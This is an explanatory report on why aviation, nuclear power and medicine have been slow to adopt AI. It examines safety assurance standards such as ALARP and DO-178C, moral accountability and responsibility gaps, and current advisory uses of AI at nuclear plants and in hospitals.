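# Why safety-critical industries have been reluctant to adopt AI, and how it strains safety assurance and moral accountability

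## Safety assurance, moral accountability and the claim that AI strains both

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can directly kill or injure people or release serious hazards. Examples include an airliner's flight controls, a reactor's emergency shutdown system and a hospital ventilator. Aviation and nuclear power depend on such systems, and they adopt new technology only if someone has shown in advance that it is acceptably safe and someone can answer for it if it turns out not to be. Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020) argued in *Artificial intelligence in health care* that artificial intelligence (AI) makes both conditions harder to meet, and that this partly explains why these industries have been reluctant to consider it.

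Airline travel shows how high a standard a new component has to meet. Flying is already so safe that the component could improve the record only slightly but could make it much worse. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (National Academies, 2025) puts the fatality risk of commercial jets in 2022 at 0.11 per million sectors (single flights). At that rate, a person could fly once a day for about 25,000 years, on average, before being in a fatal accident. The figure comes from IATA (2023), the airlines' trade association, and also covers turboprops, which had four of that year's five fatal accidents, so the risk for jets alone was lower. The risk varies considerably from year to year. IATA (2026) reports 0.06 for 2024 and 0.17 for 2025, when there were eight fatal accidents in 38.7 million flights. Even at the 2025 rate, a person could fly daily for about 16,000 years, on average,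 before being in a fatal accident.

### How severity sets the evidence

Safety assurance means giving justified confidence, before and during use, that a system is acceptably safe, since no engineer can show that it carries no risk at all. The confidence needed depends on the consequences of failure, so flight controls require stronger evidence than seat-back entertainment. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *AC 25.1309-1B*, issued in August 2024 as guidance for large airliners, grades failures by their effects and sets an allowable probability for each grade.

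| Severity | Typical effect | Allowed probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 or less (no calculation required) |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possible injuries | About 1 in 100,000 or less |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a small number of people, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | About 1 in 10 million or less |
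| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion or less |

One failure in a billion hours is one in about 114,000 years of continuous flight. The FAA also requires that no single failure lead to catastrophe, and it uses the calculated probabilities to support engineering judgement, not replace it.

Engineers can measure the failure rates of parts that wear out, but design mistakes are harder to quantify. Engineers used to look for them by testing a system exhaustively, but the FAA accepts that this may be impossible for a complex system, because nobody can list every state it might enter, or impractical, because it would take too many tests. Developers then rely on a disciplined process in which they write down what the system must do, check that these requirements are complete and correct, and verify that the design meets them. The severity of a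 possible failure determines how rigorous this work must be, and that rigor is graded as an assurance level. On one common scale from 1 to 4, according to the National Academies, traffic lights might need only level 1, while electronic flight controls would need level 4.

### The safety case and ALARP

Developers often write a safety case, a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. In 2014, for example, the FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, recommended that manufacturers submit safety cases for infusion pumps, which feed drugs into patients at a controlled rate.

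The manufacturer of an infusion pump, for example, claims that the pump protects the patient from air in the line. In the argument, the manufacturer lists the ways air could get in (the FDA names careless priming, loose or broken tubing and an incompatible infusion set) and gives a control for each, such as a sensor that stops the motor and sounds an alarm. The evidence is the record of tests on that sensor and alarm. A reviewer can then ask what happens if the alarm stays silent. The FDA lists a failed sensor, a dead speaker and a wrongly set threshold among the causes, and the manufacturer has to deal with those too.

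Pumps still malfunctioned, which is why the FDA wrote its guidance. Software errors, alarm failures and wrong doses were among the most common complaints. Manufacturers sometimes reported the cause as "unknown", but later analysis traced many of those cases to design problems that the manufacturers could have corrected. With enough effort, an investigator could often trace a malfunction to a decision that somebody had made and could change.

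A safety case also needs a standard for what counts as "acceptably" safe. In the United Kingdom that standard is ALARP, short for "as low as reasonably practicable". *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) wrote for its own staff, takes the test from a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment. An operator must adopt a measure that reduces risk unless the money, time or trouble would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. It would not have to spend £1 million to save five workers from bruised knees, but it would have to spend that much to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people. The test deliberately favours safety, so a measure can be compulsory even when the money, time and trouble outweigh the benefit. Some risk remains, and the HSE states that harm will sometimes occur even where risk is ALARP.

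Most ALARP decisions involve no arithmetic. Inspectors compare what an operator does with recognised good practice. If a new technology has no such practice behind it, the operator has to argue from first principles. The ALARP presumption would favour installing a learned monitor if a company could demonstrate that it made an explosion much less likely at modest cost, but this is hard to demonstrate.

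### Written code and learned behaviour

A reactor protection system acts automatically when a measured quantity passes a defined limit. An engineer chose the limit, another engineer can ask why, and a test can show whether the system responds when the reading crosses it. The NRC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan*, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission circulated in draft in 2022 and finalised in 2023, contrasts this with an autonomous system, where training on data determines both the point at which the system acts and the action it takes. (Following an executive order of September 2026 the agency is replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in its communications, as the NRC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) explains. The technologies are the same.)

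A machine-learning component, commonly a neural network, gets its behaviour from being fitted to data rather than from a programmer's instructions. To train a neural network, a program compares the network's outputs with the right answers on a large set of examples, then adjusts millions or billions of numerical parameters to reduce a measure of error called the loss. People write the training program and choose the examples, but nobody writes the rule that the finished network follows.

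The National Academies describe several resulting difficulties. Training rarely brings the loss to zero, and even zero loss on the training examples would not guarantee correct answers on new ones. Engineers cannot trust the network on inputs unlike those it learned from. With camera images, it is hard even to identify those inputs, because every picture is far from every other when measured pixel by pixel. Existing methods are also poor at flagging unfamiliar inputs when they arrive, and reading the parameters does not reveal where the gaps are. An engineer can ask what requirement the pump's alarm threshold serves, but cannot usefully ask the same about one parameter in a network that recognises runways.

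The National Academies also compared a 5 per cent error rate on ImageNet, an image-recognition test, with the failure rates of less than one in a billion that standards require of the most critical subsystems. The comparison is loose, since errors are measured per image and failures over time in operation, but the gap of more than seven orders of magnitude is large enough to matter despite that difference.

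How much these problems matter depends on what the AI component does. A program that searches records or drafts paperwork can waste people's time, but someone usually reads its output before an error can affect the plant. An advisory system recommends an action and leaves the final decision to a person, while a controlling system acts by itself.

The NRC sorts uses of AI into four levels. At Level 1, AI helps with guidance or office processes that would not affect the plant's safety or control. At Level 2, an algorithm makes recommendations that could affect them, and a person vets and carries them out. At Level 3, the algorithm makes decisions and operates under human supervision, and at Level 4 it does so without human intervention. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, has three levels: assistance to people, cooperation between people and AI, and advanced automation in which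 the human may be remote or absent. The two sets of levels do not correspond. EASA's Level 2 includes systems that EASA describes as taking decisions automatically under human oversight, which the NRC would put at its Level 3. Someone who knows only that an industry "uses AI" therefore knows very little about how much it has entrusted to AI.

### Moral accountability

Someone is morally accountable when it is appropriate to praise them, blame them or demand an explanation from them. This is distinct from legal liability, and either can exist without the other. A manufacturer may owe compensation for a defective part even though nobody there did anything blameworthy. A technician who noticed a colleague's careless repair and kept quiet may deserve blame without being legally liable. Habli and colleagues do not address questions of law in their article.

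Many philosophers think it is fair to blame a person for an action only if that person meets two conditions, both with roots in Aristotle.

The control condition requires that the person had enough control over the decision or action. Someone who lost control through their own recklessness cannot use the loss as an excuse.

The epistemic condition for moral accountability requires that the person adequately understood the decision and its likely consequences. Ignorance caused by negligence does not excuse them.

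If a nurse carelessly enters ten times the prescribed rate into an infusion pump, blame seems fair, because the nurse controlled the entry and should have known what it would do. If the nurse enters the right rate and a hidden fault makes the pump deliver ten times as much, the nurse neither controlled the overdose nor could have been expected to foresee it, and attention shifts to whoever designed or tested the pump.

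The University of York's *How AI might be throwing moral responsibility in healthcare off balance* gives Habli's example of a program that reads an intensive-care patient's data and advises more fluid. A doctor who weighed all the information personally was responsible for the decision. A doctor who follows the program still makes the final choice, and Habli and colleagues grant that the doctor meets both traditional conditions for being responsible for that choice, but they call this half of the picture. The program interpreted the data, the doctor could not control it while it did so, and often nobody can see how it got from the data to the advice. The doctor could regain full control by working out the answer independently, but then the program would add little. The developers and safety engineers are not obviously better placed, and Habli and colleagues conclude that nobody involved robustly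 meets the traditional conditions for the system's own decisions. A responsibility gap arises when a harm seems to call for blame but nobody meets those conditions. Philosophers dispute how real such gaps are.

### The claim and its rivals

Habli is a computer scientist, Lawton works at a hospital trust and Porter is a philosopher. Their article is about medicine, and its main example is a system that recommends treatment for sepsis. They mention aviation and nuclear power in one sentence, where they write that the challenges of safety assurance and moral accountability "explain some of the reluctance" of these and other safety-critical industries to "consider" using AI. They cite no source for this claim and do not test it.

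The claim is modest because it covers only "some" of the reluctance. A few well-documented cases would make it true, and a critic would have to show that the two strains explain almost none of the reluctance. It would be more useful to know how much they explain, and whether moral accountability explains any of it separately from safety assurance. The word "consider" is also dated. In a 2026 paper, EASA describes AI as moving from research into practical aviation applications, so the question now is what these industries will approve and rely on.

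Evidence for the assurance half of the claim would include regulators or operators rejecting or restricting an application and citing missing safety evidence, or a rule that requires something a learned component cannot provide, however much is spent on it. If the same company, with the same budget, adopts AI for documents, hesitates to use it for advice and refuses to use it for control, the stakes are probably driving the choice. It would count against the claim if these industries were just as slow to adopt conventional software, were just as wary of AI in the back office, or put AI into their most critical functions without having solved the assurance problem.

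The strain on moral accountability is harder to isolate than the strain on safety assurance. Isolating it would require cases in which reviewers accepted the evidence of safety but still held back because nobody could properly answer for the result. Such cases may be rare, because the two strains have a common cause. Habli and colleagues describe the safety engineer's difficulty in the same terms as the doctor's: assessing the risk is an epistemic challenge, and reducing it is a control challenge. An operator who says "we don't understand what it will do" has therefore given evidence of both strains.

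There are also at least five rival explanations, and some of them overlap with assurance:

- Cost. New systems may simply not pay. Assurance is itself expensive, though, so a company that pleads cost may be describing the assurance problem in an accountant's terms. The rival gains ground if uptake rises when prices fall and the demands for evidence stay put.
- Long-lived equipment. The HSE accepts that it may not be reasonably practicable to bring older plant up to modern standards. This would hold back written code and learned components alike, which makes it one of the easier rivals to check.
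- Security. Small, deliberate changes to an image can make a network misread it; the National Academies show a school bus that a network took for an ostrich. But the FDA already counts intentional security breaches among the sources of hazard for a pump manufacturer to consider, so part of this worry belongs inside the safety case.
- Liability. A company may fear lawsuits and have no view at all about who deserves blame. An indemnity or a clear statute would remove that fear and leave the moral problem where it was.
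- Scarce data. Eight fatal accidents in a year give a network very little to learn from. If data were the real obstacle, AI should spread fastest wherever records are plentiful, however high the stakes. Thin data is also a reason to distrust a network's output, however, and to that extent it is an assurance problem too.

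## Where aviation, nuclear power and medicine use AI, and the reasons they give for holding back

American nuclear plants took up AI quickly in 2026. Suppliers offered it to nearly all of the country's 94 reactors, and the operators of most of them accepted, according to IT之家's *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入 AI*, a Chinese summary of an October article in the magazine IEEE Spectrum. Staff use the tools to search records, sort defect reports and draft documents, but the tools have no access to plant controls. The reluctance that Habli and colleagues describe therefore does not apply to all AI, and an explanation of it has to account for why these companies use AI for this work but not to control the plant.

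### Assistants at nuclear plants

The Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant, or NIVA, became available across the North American fleet in August 2026. It has two working parts, according to Atomic Canyon (2026), the company that developed it with three industry bodies. The Knowledge Assistant answers plain-language questions from industry documents. The Operating Experience Assistant searches reports of past events by meaning as well as by keyword to find relevant ones. Both cite the original records, so an engineer can check an answer before relying on it. NEI Magazine, a nuclear trade publication, reports that Atomic Canyon trained its models on 53 million pages of regulations, reports and technical drawings.

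It is harder to tell how much the plants use these tools. NIVA is open to plants that belong to the three industry bodies, but Atomic Canyon doesn't say how many plants or people actively use it. Its competitor Nuclearn says it has more than 65 US partners, according to IT之家, though "partner" can mean much less than daily use. NEI Magazine writes that testing at the Diablo Canyon plant in California proved that the software could handle nuclear jargon without dangerous errors, but gives no error rate and does not describe the test.

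Nuclear plants have good reason to buy a search tool, because they produce enormous amounts of paperwork to show that they comply with regulations, and the people who know their way around it are retiring. Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) quotes Trey Lauderdale, Atomic Canyon's founder, who presents the assistant as a way to expand what the existing workforce can do.

Some tools are used for more than documents. In July, Nuclearn (2026) launched a product that combines sensor readings, work history and operator logs to help staff diagnose alarms, and it says several plants already use it. Even on a routine day, a plant can produce a steady stream of low-level alarms, and someone has to separate the real faults from the nuisance alarms. An engineer who accepted a wrong diagnosis could dismiss a genuine warning, so this use is closer to the NRC's Level 2 (recommendations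 that a person vets). Nuclear News' *ANS Winter Conference* describes another AI program, from Blue Wave AI Labs, that forecasts thermal limits in boiling water reactors, which keep the fuel from overheating. Blue Wave developed it with the operators Constellation and Southern Nuclear, and the International Atomic Energy Agency gave the three companies an innovation award for it in 2025.

Atomic Canyon is also preparing a troubleshooting assistant, with a pilot planned for late 2026. According to NEI Magazine, it will suggest which component may have failed, and engineers will be able to check the suggestion against plant records before working on the equipment.

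In all of these cases the software advises and a person acts. According to IT之家, Lauderdale thinks a machine should not make decisions that might affect a plant's operation, because of regulation and risk, and he expects people to stay involved for a very long time. He sells AI to nuclear plants, so he has little reason to understate what it could do for them, although his customers presumably like to hear that people will stay involved.

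In April 2026, the United Kingdom's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) reported much less use of AI. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) says that there are "only limited examples of deployment in operational applications", particularly where AI supports safety-related functions. This is compatible with the American figures, because ONR was writing four months before NIVA's launch and a program that finds old maintenance reports does not perform a safety function.

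### Reactor control in the laboratory

Engineers have studied neural-network control of reactors since at least the 1990s, according to *Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems* (2025), a paper that proposes a new AI controller. More recent work uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns to favour those that earn a higher score. Researchers have applied it to microreactors and to load-following, which means adjusting a reactor's output as demand changes. In several of these studies, the learned controller followed changes in power more closely than a conventional controller with fixed settings.

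Tracking demand more closely improves performance, but it does not establish that the controller is safe. The same paper points out that whether a reactor controller is correct depends on the physical consequences of its actions over time. A controller could track demand better on every ordinary day and still respond badly to a stuck valve.

Automatic control does not require AI, as a thermostat shows. In July 2026, engineers at Purdue University adjusted the power of a working reactor remotely and automatically, which Patel (2026), in *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control*, reports as a first for the United States. According to SlashGear's *The US' First Digital Nuclear Reactor Is Carrying Out 'First-Of-A-Kind Experiments'*, an automated system moved the control device, and the researchers could then refine this system with an AI model that simulated the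 reactor. The article does not say that a machine-learning component controlled the reactor.

Purdue's reactor, PUR-1, is also tiny, generating about enough power to run ten microwave ovens, according to Tomorrow's World Today's *U.S.'s Only All-Digital Nuclear Reactor Begins Advanced Testing*. A separate test there did use machine learning, on a "digital twin", a computer simulation that receives live data from the reactor's sensors. The AI program predicted changes in power with 99 per cent accuracy. It had no control over the reactor, so the test could not show what would have happened if a controller had acted on the program's errors.

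More ambitiously, Idaho National Laboratory plans to demonstrate an autonomous reactor driven by AI. POWER's *INL Enlists NVIDIA on 'PROMETHEUS' AI Effort to Halve Nuclear Deployment Timelines* describes the project, which the laboratory announced with the chipmaker NVIDIA in February 2026 and calls the first of its kind. If it succeeds, AI would actually control a reactor, but three decades of research have not yet put a learned controller in charge of a commercial one.

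### Who should write the safety documents

AI has moved faster into licensing, where it produces the documents meant to show that a reactor is safe. In March 2026 the US Department of Energy (2026) announced that an AI tool called Gordian had generated a 208-page licensing document in one day, a task that typically takes a team four to six weeks. Gordian converted a preliminary safety analysis of a generic gas-cooled reactor from the department's format into the one the NRC uses for commercial licences, and listed missing information. An expert then checked the output for accuracy, gaps, consistency and grammar, and the department reported that it showed quality, rigor and depth.

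FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI* calls the result a licence application, but it was only chapter 5 of one, as Nuclear News' *The DOE’s plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026) explains. The department also doesn't say how long the expert's check took, so "one day" understates the total time. Even if the check had taken two weeks, the whole process would have been faster than the team, so AI probably does save time on this kind of task.

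The main objection is that preparing licensing documents is meant to ensure that the people responsible for the risks understand and control them. Guerra and Khlaaf made this argument in a 2025 report for the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry. They wrote before the department's demonstration, about similar plans by Microsoft, Westinghouse and Lloyd's Register. To get a licence, a company has to identify what could go wrong, estimate how likely and how serious it would be, compare possible designs and explain why the chosen one is safe, and the documents record this reasoning. If a language model writes the explanation, the file may be complete even though nobody at the company has worked through the reasoning.

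They also expect errors. A model could produce text that reads like a proper safety analysis but misinterprets a standard or omits a hazard, and a reviewer may trust it too readily. Checking every sentence properly might take longer than writing the document by hand. Guerra and Khlaaf support this with an experiment in which AI tools made experienced programmers 19 per cent slower, and a test in which leading models answered fewer than half of a set of factual questions correctly. Both results are now weak evidence, because they come from models of 2024 and early 2025 that newer ones have far surpassed. The point about understanding would still apply if the drafts had no errors, because the company's engineers might not be able to explain their own reactor.

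That objection applies less to the Energy Department's demonstration, because people had already written the safety analysis that Gordian rearranged. It applies more to a tool Idaho National Laboratory has tried with Microsoft that generates engineering and safety analysis reports. Microsoft says in Axios' *Microsoft, Google and others seek to flip the nuclear-AI script* (2025) that such drafts are meant for people to refine.

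The central question is whether an engineer learns as much from refining a draft as from writing one, and there is little evidence about it. Guerra and Khlaaf cite two NASA researchers who reviewed the literature on using language models to write safety arguments and found no studies of how this automation affects the people who have to supervise it.

Much probably depends on who refines the AI's draft. Jackson Harter, a computational scientist at Idaho National Laboratory, spent four years building reference models that the NRC uses to evaluate TerraPower's Natrium reactor in Wyoming. He told Cowboy State Daily (*Is AI Safe Enough To Develop Nuclear Power?*, 2026) that AI gets the work "between 70 and 90%" of the way and that the expert has to examine the result and remains responsible for it. Someone with his experience may well spot a missing hazard. A new employee who first learns about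 the reactor from an AI-written draft would be less able to, and a company could make that employee formally responsible without giving them the understanding that the epistemic condition requires.

The regulator could in principle catch what the applicant missed if its own staff think the application through themselves. The NRC's aims for AI are modest so far. Caroline Carusone, its chief AI officer, said in September 2026 that success would mean less administrative work for inspectors and faster searches for technical reviewers, according to FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes*. The Energy Department plans an AI agent that would check AI-generated documents against NRC guidance before anyone submits them. That might remove many mistakes, but people would have one less occasion to read the argument closely.

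### On the ground and in the air

Aviation has a similar boundary, and regulators enforce it more explicitly. Hayes and Skogstad (2025), in *From rigid orderliness to barely controlled chaos*, report that Europe and the United States restrict AI in aviation to systems that are not safety-critical and permit no machine learning during flight. They explain that AI software on an aircraft comes with a fixed database, and that data from new flights can change the software only after further development and recertification. The ban on learning during flight would not by itself exclude a network that finished training on the ground, but the restriction on safety-critical uses would still apply to it.

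Planning tools face fewer obstacles. Since 2021, for example, Alaska Airlines has used a program called Flyways to propose routes, which its dispatchers accept or reject. Traffic-flow managers can use forecasts from similar tools to see where the airspace will become crowded, then delay or reroute flights. A poor forecast wastes fuel and time, but controllers still keep the aircraft apart and pilots still fly them.

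AI has less of a track record in the cockpit. EASA expected that in early 2026 it would certify a neural network that spots other aircraft in camera images. It is unclear whether it has done so. Approval would be significant because the network would report a collision hazard, though the pilot would still decide how to respond. Hayes and Skogstad report that EASA's timetable has AI assisting and cooperating with people now, and advanced automation arriving no earlier than 2035.

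AI may be easier to introduce in air traffic control than in the cockpit. Hayes and Skogstad note that aircraft manufacturing and flight operations rely on certification and compliance, while air traffic management, which one of their interviewees called "barely controlled chaos", relies more on judging risks as they arise. An organisation that already works with a lot of uncertainty has procedures for absorbing a bit more, though presumably only within limits.

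### Why medicine has gone further

Medicine has adopted far more AI than aviation or nuclear power. The FDA's public list of AI-enabled medical devices passed 1,200 in 2025, and about three-quarters of them were for radiology. The list records which devices may be sold, not how many hospitals use them. It also does not sort devices by how autonomously they operate, so it is hard to say exactly what share only advise. A typical radiology program marks a suspicious area on a scan or moves an urgent scan up the queue, and a doctor reads the image. One exception is IDx-DR, which the FDA authorised in 2018. It checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and gives a result without a clinician interpreting the image.

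This contrast is hard to explain if moral accountability is the main reason for holding back. Habli and colleagues developed their account of accountability from a medical example, so the strain should be at least as severe in hospitals as in cockpits, yet 1,200 devices have reached the market. Differences in the assurance problem fit the pattern better. A misread scan usually harms one patient, while a failure in flight controls can kill everyone on board. Doctors also miss things fairly often, so an imperfect program can still improve on current practice, whereas commercial flying leaves very little room for improvement.

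The comparison has other explanations, however. Hospitals hold huge archives of scans with diagnoses attached, so if good data were the main constraint, we would expect radiology to dominate the FDA's list, as it does. Medicine may also face the accountability problem but manage it by normally keeping a doctor between the program and the patient.

### What people say when asked

EASA asked 231 aviation professionals about eight hypothetical uses of AI, and 66.7 per cent rejected at least one. That figure is compatible with fairly broad acceptance, because it would include anyone who welcomed seven uses and rejected the eighth. If 13 per cent of respondents had rejected each use, independently of their other answers, about two-thirds would still have rejected at least one. The real rate per use is probably higher, since the same people tend to reject several. Average acceptance was 4.4 on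 a seven-point scale, slightly above the middle.

The respondents also chose to take part, and people who feel strongly about AI, in either direction, are more likely to answer a survey about its ethics. The result therefore can't be used to estimate what proportion of Europe's pilots or controllers would refuse a given tool. A larger sample recruited the same way would have the same problem. Pilots' discomfort also can't explain why an airline declines to buy a tool unless the airline consults its pilots.

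Doctors appear to want more assurance about AI even as more of them use it. The American Medical Association surveyed 1,183 US physicians in late 2024, and 66 per cent said they used some form of AI in their work, up from 38 per cent a year earlier. In the same survey, 47 per cent ranked increased oversight as the regulatory action that would most increase their trust in AI tools. "Some form of AI" includes software that drafts visit notes, so the share of doctors who let AI influence a diagnosis may be smaller than 66 per cent.

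Hayes and Skogstad interviewed fewer people but report more of their reasoning. They spoke for about an hour each with ten experts in aviation safety or AI, who averaged 31 years of work experience. Eight were in Europe, and five worked in the public sector. They were asked how AI might change safety thinking and practice, so their answers describe concerns about adoption and only indirectly explain why aviation has held back.

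Many of the ten worried about certification. One said that an engineer who certifies a system today expects it to behave the same way in ten years, but a system that keeps learning may not. Freezing the network would deal with that, but another pointed out that each retraining can create hazards the previous version did not have. Most still thought some form of certification was possible. One compared a machine-learning component to a light bulb, because an engineer cannot predict when a particular bulb will fail but can know the average time between failures and design around it. Another doubted that it made sense to certify a system in advance if it is designed to evolve.

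Several doubted that AI would cope with rare emergencies, because nearly all flight data come from normal operations. One added that sensors miss much of what matters in an emergency. A pilot may notice a smell or an odd vibration that never enters the data.

The experts also disagreed about who should be responsible for what AI does. US law makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the operation of an aircraft. One interviewee saw AI as an engineering component and would hold its designer responsible. Another wanted the pilot or controller to keep "safety agency", even in a more supervisory role. Both could hold these positions about a component with an excellent safety record, so their disagreement is some of the better evidence that people worry about accountability separately from assurance. But Hayes and Skogstad expect responsibility to shift only in the longer term. In the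 short term, they expect AI only to advise and the pilot's legal position to stay the same.

In nuclear power, suppliers and regulators speak publicly more than staff do. NPX (2026), a consultancy that helps utilities adopt AI, lists the difficulties its customers face, and Mint's *Nuclear power is back* quotes an engineer and a market analyst on why plants put off new technology. The table includes their reasons alongside the others.

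| Source | Whose view | Main reasons or concerns |
|---|---|---|
| EASA's ethics survey | 231 self-selected aviation professionals | Limits of AI performance, safety, accountability, data protection, loss of skill |
| Hayes and Skogstad | Ten aviation experts | Certification, rare events, responsibility, loss of skill |
| ONR | The UK nuclear regulator | Unfamiliar ways of failing, no agreed methods of assurance |
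| NPX | A consultancy, about its customers | Accuracy, cybersecurity, regulatory confidence, getting staff to adopt it |
| Mint | A laboratory engineer and a market analyst | Cost, lost operating time |

Assurance appears in four of the five rows and accountability in two, both from aviation. These counts are a rough guide, since one row is a survey and another is a press release, and they don't show that assurance is twice as important. The order of the concerns within a row has no meaning. It is fair to say that people in these industries raise assurance readily and in several forms, and that accountability usually comes up alongside it.

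Some of the caution comes from industry. ONR writes that its recent trial exercise explored more ambitious uses of AI than the industry partners had originally proposed.

### Cost, age and habit

Cost explains some of the delay at existing plants. Argonne National Laboratory built a diagnostic tool called PRO-AID that monitors a plant and explains to staff when something seems wrong. As of April 2025, no commercial nuclear plant had adopted it, according to Mint. Richard Vilim, a senior engineer at Argonne, said the benefit did not always obviously justify the cost at older plants. The average American reactor was about 42 years old. Bob Johnson, a Gartner analyst, said an upgrade can mean taking a plant off the grid for an extended period.

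Fifteen months later, several plants were using Nuclearn's alarm tool, which does a broadly similar job and was built to connect to the plants' existing data systems. If that made it cheaper and less disruptive to install, cost was a barrier to advisory tools and has started to fall. The two products differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. It also does not apply to AI used for control, where the expensive part may be the evidence of safety.

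Habit is a more serious alternative explanation, because these industries were slow to adopt new technology long before neural networks were available. Purdue's PUR-1, converted in 2019, was the first American reactor with fully digital safety and control systems. Tomorrow's World Today describes it as still the only fully digital reactor that the NRC has licensed, although other countries already use digital controls. Such systems don't require machine learning. An American operator that has kept its dials and switches for forty years would probably be slow to install an AI controller even if AI posed no special problem.

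Aviation has a comparable tradition. Hayes and Skogstad cite the sociologist John Downer, who attributes much of the safety of commercial flying to "innovative restraint", in which manufacturers change their designs slowly and learn from very large numbers of flights. One interviewee described companies that spend five years researching, testing and qualifying a component and then do not want to change it. The regulators among the ten interviewees worried that AI developers would release new versions before anyone had assessed how the old ones performed in service.

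How far this undermines Habli and colleagues' argument depends on why operators resist change. If they resist all change because it is a nuisance, AI adds little to the explanation. Downer, however, treats restraint as a form of assurance, since a stable design gives engineers time to discover its faults. On that reading, the reluctance is older than AI, and AI makes it worse by changing faster and being harder to inspect. The American record with digital controls suggests that both explanations are partly true, which makes it difficult to say how much of the delay is due to AI in particular.

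Security matters mostly where AI would need new connections or sensitive data. Purdue's researchers imagine staff running several reactors from a distant control room, which would depend on a link that an attacker could target. Guerra and Khlaaf add that a model with access to confidential reactor designs could leak them, or that someone could tamper with its training data to make it write misleading safety documents. NIVA's suppliers have addressed some of these risks by running software on the plants' own isolated networks. This was enough for search tools, which suggests that security concerns mostly make adoption harder rather than prevent it, at least while the software cannot operate anything.

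Nuclear operators are buying AI partly because they cannot replace the people who retire, so fear of job losses seems a weak explanation for their caution. Loss of skill is harder to dismiss. Several of Hayes and Skogstad's experts asked how pilots would stay competent if they mostly watched a machine and had to take over when something went wrong. New pilots now learn by flying beside a captain. One expert observed that if airlines moved to a single pilot with AI support, new pilots would need a captain's ability before starting the job.

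## What certification rules require and what machine learning cannot supply

Regulators might keep AI out of critical aircraft systems from general caution, or because machine learning cannot supply the evidence they require of any software. The rules for aircraft software help to separate these explanations, because the people who wrote them were not thinking about neural networks. Most developers of airborne software follow a 2011 standard called DO-178C. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) traces the standard's main requirements to 1992, about twenty years before neural networks became good at recognising images.

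The FAA accepts DO-178C as one way to show that software meets the regulations, but the law does not require it, and a developer may propose a different method. The developer must then convince the agency that the alternative gives comparable confidence, so a product that cannot follow DO-178C is much harder to get approved, even though no rule bans it.

The standard has five assurance levels, based on how severe a software failure could be. Level A is for software whose failure could be catastrophic, B for hazardous, C for major and D for minor. Level E software has no effect on safety.

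### A collision warning as written code

Suppose an aircraft has to warn its pilot of another aircraft on a collision course. The numbers in this example are made up, but the steps come from DO-178C.

The developer starts from the system requirement, "warn of an aircraft on a collision course". Nobody can program this directly because it gives no distance or time. The developer therefore writes a more detailed requirement that the software must give a warning if the two aircraft, keeping their present course and speed, would pass within 300 metres of each other in less than 25 seconds. Before anyone writes code, pilots and safety engineers can argue about whether 25 seconds is long enough.

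The design turns this requirement into a calculation. The software divides the distance between the aircraft by their closing speed to estimate the time left. An aircraft 3 kilometres away and closing at 150 metres per second is 20 seconds away, which is soon enough for a warning. At 6 kilometres it would be 40 seconds away, and the software would not issue a warning. The low-level requirements list three conditions that must all hold: the aircraft are getting closer, the time left is under 25 seconds, and the predicted miss distance is under 300 metres. A programmer then writes a line of code that checks all three.

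Traceability connects these steps in both directions. At level A, according to Zietsman, developers must trace every system requirement through two layers of software requirements to the source code and the tests, and trace every piece of source code back up. Tracing forwards reveals requirements that nobody implemented, while tracing backwards reveals code that no requirement calls for, which counts as a certification problem even if the code works correctly. An engineer can ask, for example, why the line checks that the aircraft are getting closer. Without that check, an aircraft flying away would give the pilot a false alarm, because its closing speed is negative, which makes its "time left" negative and therefore less than 25.

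Engineers derive the tests from the requirements rather than the code, so that a programmer's misunderstanding of a requirement does not carry over into the tests. They would test an aircraft 24 seconds away, one 26 seconds away, one flying away, and a case where the sensor returns no reading. They don't need to test every value below 24, because the code compares the time with a single number and treats 10 seconds and 20 seconds alike.

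Finally, the engineers measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code the tests exercised. At level C, the tests must run every statement. At level B, they must also make every decision come out both ways, and at level A they must show that each condition within a decision can change the result by itself. Four tests are enough to do this for the collision warning:

| Getting closer? | Under 25 seconds? | Under 300 metres? | Warning? |
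|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Yes | Yes | No | No |

Each of the last three rows differs from the first in one condition, and the warning disappears each time. If the tests do not exercise some of the code, then a test or a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there.

### The same warning as a neural network

This code needs the other aircraft's position and closing speed. A glider without a transponder, the radio device that makes an aircraft visible to such systems, would not provide either. A camera might still pick up the glider as a few dark pixels against a cloud. Nobody knows how to write a rule that reliably tells a glider from a bird or a speck of dirt in those pixels, so a developer could instead train a network on videos in which people have marked the aircraft that were on a collision course.

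The developer can keep the system requirement the same and add measurable targets, such as a detection rate in daylight, but cannot write the next layer down, which would state what the network should do with any given arrangement of pixels. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written for ONR by the British safety consultancy Adelard, concludes that the training data become the specification in practice. If the people who marked the videos overlooked distant gliders, the data specify that distant gliders need no warning, regardless of the written requirement.

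The design step has a similar gap. Developers choose the number of layers and units in the network, but training sets its weights. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the joint AI committee of the aviation standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, contrasts conventional design, "done by humans for humans", with a low-level design that a machine develops and that engineers cannot trace directly to the aircraft's needs. The committee had published these concerns in 2021 as the industry's consensus.

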